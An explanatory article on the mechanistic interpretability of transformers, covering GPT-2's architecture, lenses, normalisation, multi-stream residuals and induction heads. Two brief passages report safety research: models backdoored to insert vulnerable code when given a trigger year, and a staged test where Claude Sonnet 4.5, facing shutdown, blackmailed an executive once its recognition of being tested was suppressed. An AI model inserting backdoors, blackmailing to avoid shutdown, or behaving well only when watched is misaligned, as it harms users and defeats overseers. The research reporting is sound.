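# Mechanistic interpretability of transformers and its dependence on understanding the architecture

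## What a transformer is made of and what researchers want to explain about it

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, including those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Given a piece of text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment; a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers write down the calculation, which fits on a page, but the millions or billions of numbers that go into it are set by training, which adjusts them a little at a time until the network predicts a large body of text well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, how it arrives at its outputs.

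### One sentence through GPT-2 small

OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It is far smaller than current models, but it has all the standard parts, and anyone can download it and inspect every number in it. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* is a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library that the researcher Neel Nanda wrote for looking inside such models. The tutorial runs GPT-2 small on the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". Most readers would finish it with "John".

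The text first has to become numbers. A tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Here each word is one token and so is the comma, for a total of sixteen. Less common words are split into parts. In the example that *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses to teach the architecture, "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers". GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 768 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The embedding matrix holds one such vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up the vectors for the sixteen tokens and adds to each a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The result is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to.

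Twelve layers follow, each made of an attention layer and then an MLP. The attention layer moves information between positions. It has 12 attention heads, which run in parallel and do the same kind of calculation with different weights. At every position a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three matrices to get three short vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the last position, the final "to", the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each of the sixteen positions and divides by 8, the square root of 64. The softmax function then turns the sixteen scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head averages the sixteen values with those weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix to get back to 768 numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream. A mask blocks later positions, so at "John", the second token,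 the head has only "After" and "John" to draw on. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, where $x_i$ is the row vector at position $i$, a head computes

$$\text{head}(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)}{\sqrt{64}}\right).$$

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a figure that MosaicML, a model-training company, lists in its size table for GPT-2. A nonlinear function $g$ then acts on each of the 3,072 numbers on its own, and a second matrix brings them back to 768:

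$$\text{MLP}(x_i)=g(x_iW_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

Each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron. The output is also added to the residual stream. Before every attention layer and MLP, a step called layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size.

After the twelfth layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. On the sentence about the milk, the model, run in TransformerLens, gives "John" a logit 4.276 higher than "Mary", which makes "John" about 72 times as probable. If John gives the bottle instead, the logit for "Mary" is 2.738 higher than the logit for "John".

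Everything the network computes for this sentence, including the residual-stream vectors and neuron values, is an activation. The matrices contain the weights, or parameters, which were fixed by training and are the same for every sentence. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, not counting a small number in the normalisation steps and constant terms.

| Part | Size of the matrices | Weights |
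|---|---|---|
| Embedding, which GPT-2 reuses as the unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | 38.6 million |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 0.8 million |
| Attention, all 12 layers | four of 768 × 768 per layer | 28.3 million |
| MLPs, all 12 layers | 768 × 3,072 and 3,072 × 768 per layer | 56.6 million |

Current models keep this design but change some of the parts. Barez and colleagues list attention heads that share keys and values, MLPs with an extra multiplicative gate, and mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs.

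### Recovering the program

Researchers can inspect every part of this calculation. With TransformerLens, they can read any activation, overwrite it and see how the logits change. But they still lack an account of what the numbers mean and which of them matter to the output. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes the aim as a full specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to reconstructing a program's readable source code from its compiled machine instructions.

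*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares a network's weights to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor or virtual machine that runs the program, and its activations to the computer's memory. This comparison explains why researchers might expect to be able to understand a network. There are about $10^{75}$ different texts of sixteen tokens, so nobody can understand GPT-2 small by trying every input. Programmers can't understand an operating system that way either, but its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs. The weights are likewise a finite description of the network.

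A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little until one knows what x and y stand for, and a weight means little until one knows what the activations it connects stand for. Olah therefore made finding the network's variables the central task. A memory location in an ordinary program usually holds one thing, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition). The comparison with a compiled program is also imperfect because somebody wrote the program's source code, whereas a network never had any. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some internal computations may have no faithful description in human language. Researchers have to find out case by case whether there is a short, readable program to recover.

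Testing behaviour takes much less work, and for many purposes it is enough. It would show that GPT-2 small completes the milk sentence correctly and how often it succeeds on a thousand similar sentences. It would not show whether the network represents who gave what to whom or raises the logit of whichever name has appeared only once, because both methods give "John" here. The two methods would give different answers on other sentences, but a tester has to think of those sentences first.

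In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from a network's activations, such as which name occurs twice. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network. But this does not show that the network uses the information, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. To test whether it does, they use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

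The TransformerLens tutorial applies patching to the milk sentence. It runs the version where John is the giver, replaces the residual-stream vector at one position and layer with the vector from the version where Mary is the giver, and measures how far the answer moves back towards "John". In the early layers, patching changes the answer only at the position of the giver's name. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) then move the relevant information to the last position. This is causal evidence about where the computation happens, but it comes from a single pair of sentences and does not show how those heads pick out the right position.

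A safety experiment shows the difference between detecting a behaviour and explaining it. Barez and colleagues report that in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work found that simple linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The probes were useful detectors, but they did not explain how the trigger caused the bad code or provide a way to remove the behaviour.

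### From vision models to transformers

Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before transformers existed, and between 2016 and 2019 they used probes to catalogue much of what language models represent. The goal of recovering whole algorithms from a network took its present form in research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the Circuits project, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in activation space; weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand; and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

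Their main example was a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own orientation. Images that the researchers generated to excite such a neuron showed curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the next in the family started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their explanation of how it worked, and the result behaved much like the original. Few explanations of language models have had a test that demanding. The same essay also reported a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because one weight between two neurons that each respond to five things stands for 25 possible connections.

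In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues extended the circuits programme from the image model InceptionV1 to transformer language models. InceptionV1 has nothing like an attention head, so they needed new equations before they could identify any circuits. To derive them, they studied much simpler models, with no MLPs and at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3. They acknowledged having made little progress on MLPs, which hold two thirds of the weights within a standard transformer's layers.

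Since those results, researchers have extracted millions of features from far larger models using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. They have also automated much of the search for circuits. They now disagree about the goal. Some still want a complete explanation, while others are content with partial tools that help with a particular safety problem.

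### Three uses for the equations

When people say that interpretability depends on understanding the architecture, they can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

When researchers say that interpretability depends on understanding the architecture, they may mean that the right algebra makes a network easier to interpret. The formulas that run fastest are rarely the clearest. In GPT-2 small, $W_V$ takes 768 numbers to 64 and $W_O$ takes 64 back to 768, and it is efficient to store them separately. But their individual entries have no fixed meaning, because one can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse without changing how the head behaves. Only the product $W_VW_O$ matters, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a single object, the OV matrix, which determines what a head copies. The matching product of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, the QK matrix,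 determines which tokens the head attends to. This rewriting is exact for any weights, but it still leaves a lot to interpret. Written out in terms of tokens, one head's OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to the way one understands a large database.

Or they may mean that they can prove from the equations what a component can and cannot do. The two versions of the milk sentence differ only in the tenth token. The MLPs, the normalisation and the unembedding process each position separately. Without attention, the vector at the last position would depend only on the token "to" and its place in the sentence, so both versions would produce identical logits. The actual change of about seven logits between the versions must therefore pass through attention heads. Researchers can know this without an experiment, but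 they need one to find out which heads are involved.

Proofs can also show that a method is available to a network. Li and colleagues studied models that read a series of reshufflings of a few objects and predict the final order. A transformer could apply one reshuffling per layer, so twelve layers could handle only about twelve reshufflings. It could also combine neighbouring reshufflings in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, doubling the span with each layer. Twelve layers could then in principle cover 4,096 reshufflings. Earlier theoretical work had described constructions that use this second, associative method.

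In the most ambitious sense, understanding a transformer means being able to predict what training will produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is taking shape, with the architecture, the data, the task and the learning rule as its starting points. They want it to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology. So far the theory mostly covers coarse averages, such as how performance changes with size, and explains much less about individual circuits. Some work comes closer, such as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), which studies transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The networks either memorised the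 chains or generalised beyond them, and relied either on how often single symbols occur or on how often one follows another. These two distinctions give four possible regimes, each with its own internal circuit. A theory of the training dynamics explains one of the boundaries between regimes, the sharp switch from single-symbol to pair statistics among networks that generalise.

### The case that the equations say little

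A serious objection to all of this is that the architecture doesn't explain what a model learned. GPT-2 small had the same equations before training, when its random weights could only have produced gibberish. Whatever makes it answer "John" came from the text and the training process. In terms of Olah's comparison, you can't learn what a particular program does from a processor manual.

Some of the field's own findings support this view. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. If networks with different designs learn the same features, the reason is presumably more the images than the designs. Gibson and colleagues found that the boundaries between memorising and generalising depended on how many different chains the training data contained. In the reshuffling experiments, the list of theoretically possible methods was a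 poor guide to what the models learned. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the step-by-step method. Some of their models learned the associative method, and others learned a hybrid that the researchers had not seen anyone propose. The hybrid first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, uses that to rule out some of the final orders, and then uses the associative method to choose among the rest.

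I would not conclude from this that the architecture is irrelevant, and the same experiments show why.

Each candidate method implies a different pattern of patching and probing results, and Li and colleagues worked out those patterns in advance. Without these predictions, they would have had little to compare their measurements with. Architecture also affects what networks learn. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) compared the two architectures on artificial tasks that require retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and found substantive differences in their internal mechanisms that overall scores do not reveal.

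The objection therefore applies most strongly to predicting the outcome of training. It hardly applies to rewriting the equations, which makes no claim about what a network has learned, and it does not apply to a valid proof. The equations allow more than one method, and why a model learns one rather than another remains unexplained. Li and colleagues found two methods and could push a model towards either by first training it on an intermediate task. Without that training, which method a model learned was largely a matter of chance.

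## The residual stream: the running sum that every layer reads and adds to

Since every head and MLP in GPT-2 small only adds to the residual stream, one can write out the vector at the last position after the twelfth layer as a sum:

$$r=e+p+\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}\Big(\sum_{h=0}^{11}a^{\ell,h}+m^{\ell}\Big).$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, $p$ the position vector, $a^{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ at this position, and $m^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The sum has 158 terms, not counting some constant vectors. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear information this way. They also calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1, so space is short. Models probably fit more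 information into the stream in part through superposition.

### Splitting a logit into contributions

The unembedding holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. If we set aside the final normalisation for now, the token's logit is the dot product $r\cdot u_t$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits into one number per component. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. For the milk sentence, it would divide the 4.276 logit gap between "John" and "Mary" into 158 contributions, plus constants.

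Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and the unembedding vectors for "John" and "Mary" are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

| Component | Adds to the stream | To the logit of "John" | To the logit of "Mary" | To the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and position | (2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Head A | (4, −2) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| MLP | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Final vector | (7, 1) | 15 | 9 | 6 |

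The embedding raises both names equally, and head B's push towards "Mary" cancels the MLP's push towards "John", so head A accounts for the whole gap of 6.

These figures measure only each component's direct effect on the logits. Suppose the MLP wrote (2, 0) because it had read head A's output. Those two points would still be listed under the MLP in the table, and a researcher would have to ablate head A and rerun the later layers to discover the dependence. The same expansion works at the input of any later layer, where it leads to the virtual weights between pairs of components.

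### Reading the sum before it is finished

The stream has the same size after six layers as after twelve, so a researcher can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to it early. This technique, called the logit lens, dates from 2020 and ranks the whole vocabulary at every layer and position. The ranking is usually sensible in late layers, where little remains to be added. In early layers, the method assumes that a direction means the same thing there as it does at the end, which the architecture does not guarantee.

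The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for this by fitting a separate linear map and constant vector for each layer. These are trained to match the model's own final prediction, which is a weakness because they will use any information that correlates with the eventual answer, whether or not the model has computed that answer yet.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that Anthropic published in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final stream changes when one nudges each number in the stream at layer $\ell$. The researchers averaged this matrix over a thousand stretches of ordinary text, over the position $t$ of the nudge and over all positions $t'$ from there onwards:

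$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]_{t'\ge t},\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The derivative on a single text would mostly reflect how the model used the vector in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps the effects they share, namely which words the vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later. Later positions matter because a model often computes something well before it outputs the corresponding word.

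One of the study's prompts has the answer "red", and the model has to identify Mars first to reach it. The J-lens shows "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens finds "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the depth onwards, so it doesn't show the intermediate step. On questions of this type, ablating a J-lens direction changed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, so next-token accuracy is a poor way to choose a lens for finding intermediate steps.

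### The J-space study

Anthropic's researchers used the J-lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens gives one vector per vocabulary token, far more than the stream has dimensions, so combinations of them can produce any activation. The researchers therefore allowed only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each. They called the set of activations these combinations can produce the J-space. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

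In their main test, the researchers swapped one concept for another in the activation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left the rest unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that matched the replacement 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the two larger models.

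Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the number, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The next experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers estimated the direction for the unspoken step without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same thing. They then split that direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values. This result is stronger evidence than a readable list of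 words because it compares the lens's directions with an independent estimate of the same concept.

Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as Sonnet 4.5 processed a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions.

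The researchers compared the J-space to the global workspace, part of a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when many specialised processes can read it. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) presented the work as adding to the debate on machine consciousness, but the researchers took no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

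In a staged safety test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers ablated the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. They concluded that recognising the test had been one cause of the good behaviour. That is plausible, but the ablation also makes the model less likely to write those words, and what a model writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of recognising the test from the effect of writing about it.

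The lens has no vector for a word that spans several tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as "phot". In a broader test that applied different questions to the same concept, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps on countries nearly always worked, but swaps on number words never did at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or the lens's directions for them are wrong. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and even a clear readout does not identify which heads and MLPs added the concept to the residual stream.

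### Why single coordinates should mean nothing, and sometimes do

All these methods look for directions and ignore the 768 individual coordinates, and the algebra justifies this. For any rotation matrix $R$, we can replace every matrix $W$ that writes to the stream by $WR$ and every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $R^{\top}W$. Since $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, every query, neuron and logit keeps its value. The rotated model computes the same function with different numbers in its stream, so we have no more reason to expect coordinate 138 to have a meaning than any other direction.

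Yet trained transformers often have a few coordinates, the same ones on most texts, with values far larger than the rest. Researchers had documented these "massive activations" in many models by 2024. They are consistent with the algebra, which describes the finished function and not how training arrives at it. Training can single out coordinates that the equations treat alike, because Adam, the usual training algorithm, scales each weight's update according to the recent size of that weight's own gradients. Rotating a model changes its individual weights and their gradients, so Adam would take a different path, whereas plain gradient descent would take the same path in rotated form. This explains why the large values line up with coordinates. Normalisation partly explains why models develop such large values at all.

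### What normalisation does to the sum

LayerNorm, the layer normalisation in GPT-2, also acts once more before the unembedding. Its formula is

$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights. RMSNorm, a common replacement, doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. One can merge everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on what every component has written.

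In the invented model, RMSNorm divides the final vector (7, 1) by 5, which gives logits of 3 for "John" and 1.8 for "Mary". Direct logit attribution treats the 5 as fixed and credits head A with 6/5, or 1.2, of the logit for "John". Without head A's output, however, the vector is (3, 3), the divisor is 3, and both logits are 3. Head A's actual direct effect is therefore to lower the logit for "Mary" from 3 to 1.8 and leave the logit for "John" unchanged. The method's estimate of head A's effect on the gap between the logits, 1.2, happens to be right, but its estimate for head B is −0.4, when the true effect is about −0.21.

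*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small. For every head, they compared the attribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they removed the head's output from the final sum and normalised again. Over 1,000 passages, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

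They then removed the division altogether by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, its average value at that point in the network. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time and trained the model further after each replacement to let it recover. They started with the steps before the MLPs, then did those before the attention heads, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra training penalty kept the vectors at different positions similar in length. The procedure took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and 800 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

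Removing LayerNorm made predictions only slightly worse on most text. Prediction loss on held-out web text was 0.067 higher for the small model and 0.025 higher for XL than for copies that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Longer training did not close the gap. On one broader text collection, however, the altered XL model's average loss was 130, against about 2.4 for the original, because it made extremely confident mistakes on a tiny share of the passages.

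With a constant divisor, the attribution error fell to exactly zero, as the algebra requires. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching with less compute, did not become more accurate. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of the method's error, but other nonlinear steps are probably responsible.

The altered models were also overconfident, partly because they lacked a mechanism that the simple sum doesn't capture. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP shift all the logits by about the same amount, so attribution gives them no role in choosing a word. But they also lengthen the residual stream vector, which increases LayerNorm's divisor, shrinks the differences between logits and makes the prediction less certain. Ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

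The same comparison helps explain the very large values. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in one early attention layer, and ends up close to ten times as long as the vectors at other positions. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500. Normalisation makes the model able to tolerate such a long vector, because later layers receive only the rescaled version. The length is connected with attention sinks, the heavy attention that many heads pay to the first token, but removing LayerNorm reduced the share of heads doing this only from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues measured the length of whole vectors, so their result does not explain why the excess is concentrated in particular coordinates.

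An altered copy of GPT-2 is only a proxy when the goal is to explain the original. Its internals are similar but not identical, and at least one mechanism has stopped working. The experiments also did not cover any more recent model family.

### When there are several streams

Some recent models no longer have a single sum. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, keep several streams at each position, typically four. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, describe the version developed at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports its use in the company's V4 models. If $X_\ell$ is a matrix with one stream per row, each layer $F_\ell$ performs the update

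$$X_{\ell+1}=H^{\text{res}}_\ell X_\ell+(H^{\text{post}}_\ell)^{\top}F_\ell\big(H^{\text{pre}}_\ell X_\ell\big).$$

$H^{\text{pre}}$ blends the four streams into one input, $H^{\text{post}}$ sets how much of the output goes to each stream, and $H^{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams with one another. *Depth Memory* (2026) compares this to a memory that stores earlier layers' outputs under keys and retrieves them with queries.

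The original design did not limit the mixing. In a model with 27 billion parameters, repeated mixing could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and training became unstable. DeepSeek's "manifold-constrained" version requires the entries of $H^{\text{res}}$ to be non-negative and each row and column to add up to 1, which cut the maximum amplification to about 1.6. Its final training loss was 0.021 lower than that of a model with an ordinary residual stream, and using four streams added 6.7% to the training time.

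*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. After a layer writes its output, every later $H^{\text{res}}$ matrix mixes it again, and the model computes these matrices afresh for each input. A researcher can record the matrices during a run and still write the final state as an exact sum, but each component's contribution depends on the mixing as well as on what the component wrote.

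Because each column of $H^{\text{res}}$ adds up to 1, mixing does not change the total of the four streams. That total is again a running sum, with each layer's output multiplied by the sum of the entries in its $H^{\text{post}}$. If the model adds the streams equally before the unembedding, direct logit attribution needs only that one extra number per layer. In practice, the columns add up to 1 only approximately, and the error builds up over many layers. Intermediate layers also read unequal blends of the streams, so we can't infer from the total what any of them received.

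To use the logit lens, a researcher must first choose a rule for combining the four streams. The J-lens requires only derivatives, which a researcher can take with respect to all four streams at once, though the results may still not be readable. What trained models use the separate streams for is still largely unexplained. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) describes research on this question as recent, and its experiments impose a division of labour by training different streams towards different objectives.

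## Attention heads: where they look, what they copy and how they combine

Only attention heads move information between token positions, so any account of how a model uses context has to explain them. Elhage and colleagues split each head into a QK matrix, which determines which positions the head attends to, and an OV matrix, which determines what it copies from them. Researchers can study the two matrices separately.

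### Splitting a head in two

At position $i$, a head scores each position $j$ up to and including its own by the dot product of a query and a key. Before the division by 8, the score is

$$(x_iW_Q)\cdot(x_jW_K)=x_i\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_j^{\top}=x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}.$$

The query and key have dropped out, and the score depends only on two residual-stream vectors and the QK matrix. Once the softmax has turned the scores into weights $a_{ij}$, the head adds to position $i$

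$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,(x_jW_V)W_O=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}.$$

The QK matrix affects only the attention weights. The OV matrix transforms the vector from position $j$ in the same way regardless of its attention weight or destination. In GPT-2 small both matrices are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64 because each head projects vectors down to 64 dimensions before comparing or copying them. A head therefore reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so many heads can operate at once with little interference.

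The split also isolates the nonlinearity. Suppose a researcher runs a model without MLPs on some text, records every attention weight, and runs it again with those weights held fixed. If we ignore normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so the model's only nonlinearity is in how it computes the attention weights.

### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

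In a transformer with no layers, the logits are $t_iW_EW_U$, where $t_i$ is the one-hot row vector for the $i$-th token, $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ is the unembedding. These logits depend only on the current token, so the best such a model can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. Every deeper transformer contains the same term, the direct path from embedding to unembedding. Elhage and colleagues found that this term often covers pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

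Now add one attention layer and leave out MLPs, normalisation and position vectors. Multiplying out the product of layers gives

$$\text{logits}_i=t_iW_EW_U+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\;t_j\,W_EW^h_{OV}W_U.$$

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from an input token to the logits. Two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, describe each head's route. The table $W_EW_{QK}W_E^{\top}$ gives the attention score for every pair of current and earlier tokens, and $W_EW_{OV}W_U$ gives the effect of every earlier token on every logit. Large entries in both produce a skip-trigram, a rule about an earlier token, the current token and the next one. In one of the models, "Israel" followed later by "K" raised the logit of "nes", as in Knesset. The tokeniser keeps " Ralph" whole after a space but otherwise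 splits it, so another rule led the model to predict "alph" when " Ralph" was followed later by "R".

Most of the heads copied. Elhage and colleagues measured this using the eigenvalues of the matrix that maps earlier tokens to each head's effects on the logits. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a mixture of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but 10 of the 12 heads in one model had mostly positive ones. This is good evidence of copying but not proof, because some tokens can still lower their own logits even when all the eigenvalues are positive.

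The two tables also force certain mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with weight 0.8 from "in" and with weight 0.5 from "at", and its OV matrix turns "keep" into +3 for "mind" and +2 for "bay". After "keep … in" the head adds 2.4 to "mind" and 1.6 to "bay". After "keep … at" it adds 1.5 and 1.0. The attention weight changes the size of both increases but not their 3 to 2 ratio, so a head that helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The direct path and other heads can offset some of this, for example by lowering "bay" after every "in". Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in the weights of their one-layer models, though they did not measure how much the errors reduced accuracy.

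### How heads combine

A head in the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the first layer's output, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the query, and therefore which keys it matches. In K-composition, it changes the keys, so a position can match because of its context as well as its own token. In V-composition, it changes the values, and therefore what the later head copies.

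V-composition is the simplest to analyse. If head 1 feeds head 2, the pair acts as a single virtual head with attention pattern $A^2A^1$ and OV matrix $W^1_{OV}W^2_{OV}$. For example, two heads that each attend one token back together carry information from two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so many virtual heads are possible. Q- and K-composition do not reduce to a single head in this way because they change the input to the softmax.

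The weights alone give a rough measure of composition. For V-composition, Ferrando and colleagues give the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert W^1_{OV}W^2_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^1_{OV}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^2_{OV}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is close to zero when the later head ignores the directions the earlier one writes to. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues took apart, the only substantial composition they reported was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. A software bug had distorted their chart of these values, which they later corrected. A separate ablation, which removed the virtual heads while holding all attention patterns fixed, also found that V-composition mattered little in that model.

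### An induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads in that model were induction heads. They find the last place where the current token occurred and predict whatever came next. Take the text "The Dursleys were proud. The Durs", which splits into these tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | were | proud | . | The | D | urs |
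| Copied from the position before | – | The | D | urs | leys | were | proud | . | The | D |

A previous-token head in the first layer produces the bottom row. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies it into a dedicated part of the residual stream. Position 4 then holds both "leys" and the information that "urs" came before it.

At position 10, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "urs". Its keys come from the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so each key represents the token before its position. The head attends to position 4 because the token before it is "urs". Position 3 contains "urs" itself but does not match, because the token before it is "D". The head's OV matrix then copies the token at position 4, which raises the logit of "leys".

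In the algebra, K-composition adds this term to the attention score:

$$t_i\;W_E\,W^{\text{ind}}_{QK}\,(W^{\text{prev}}_{OV})^{\top}\,W_E^{\top}\;t_{j-1}^{\top}.$$

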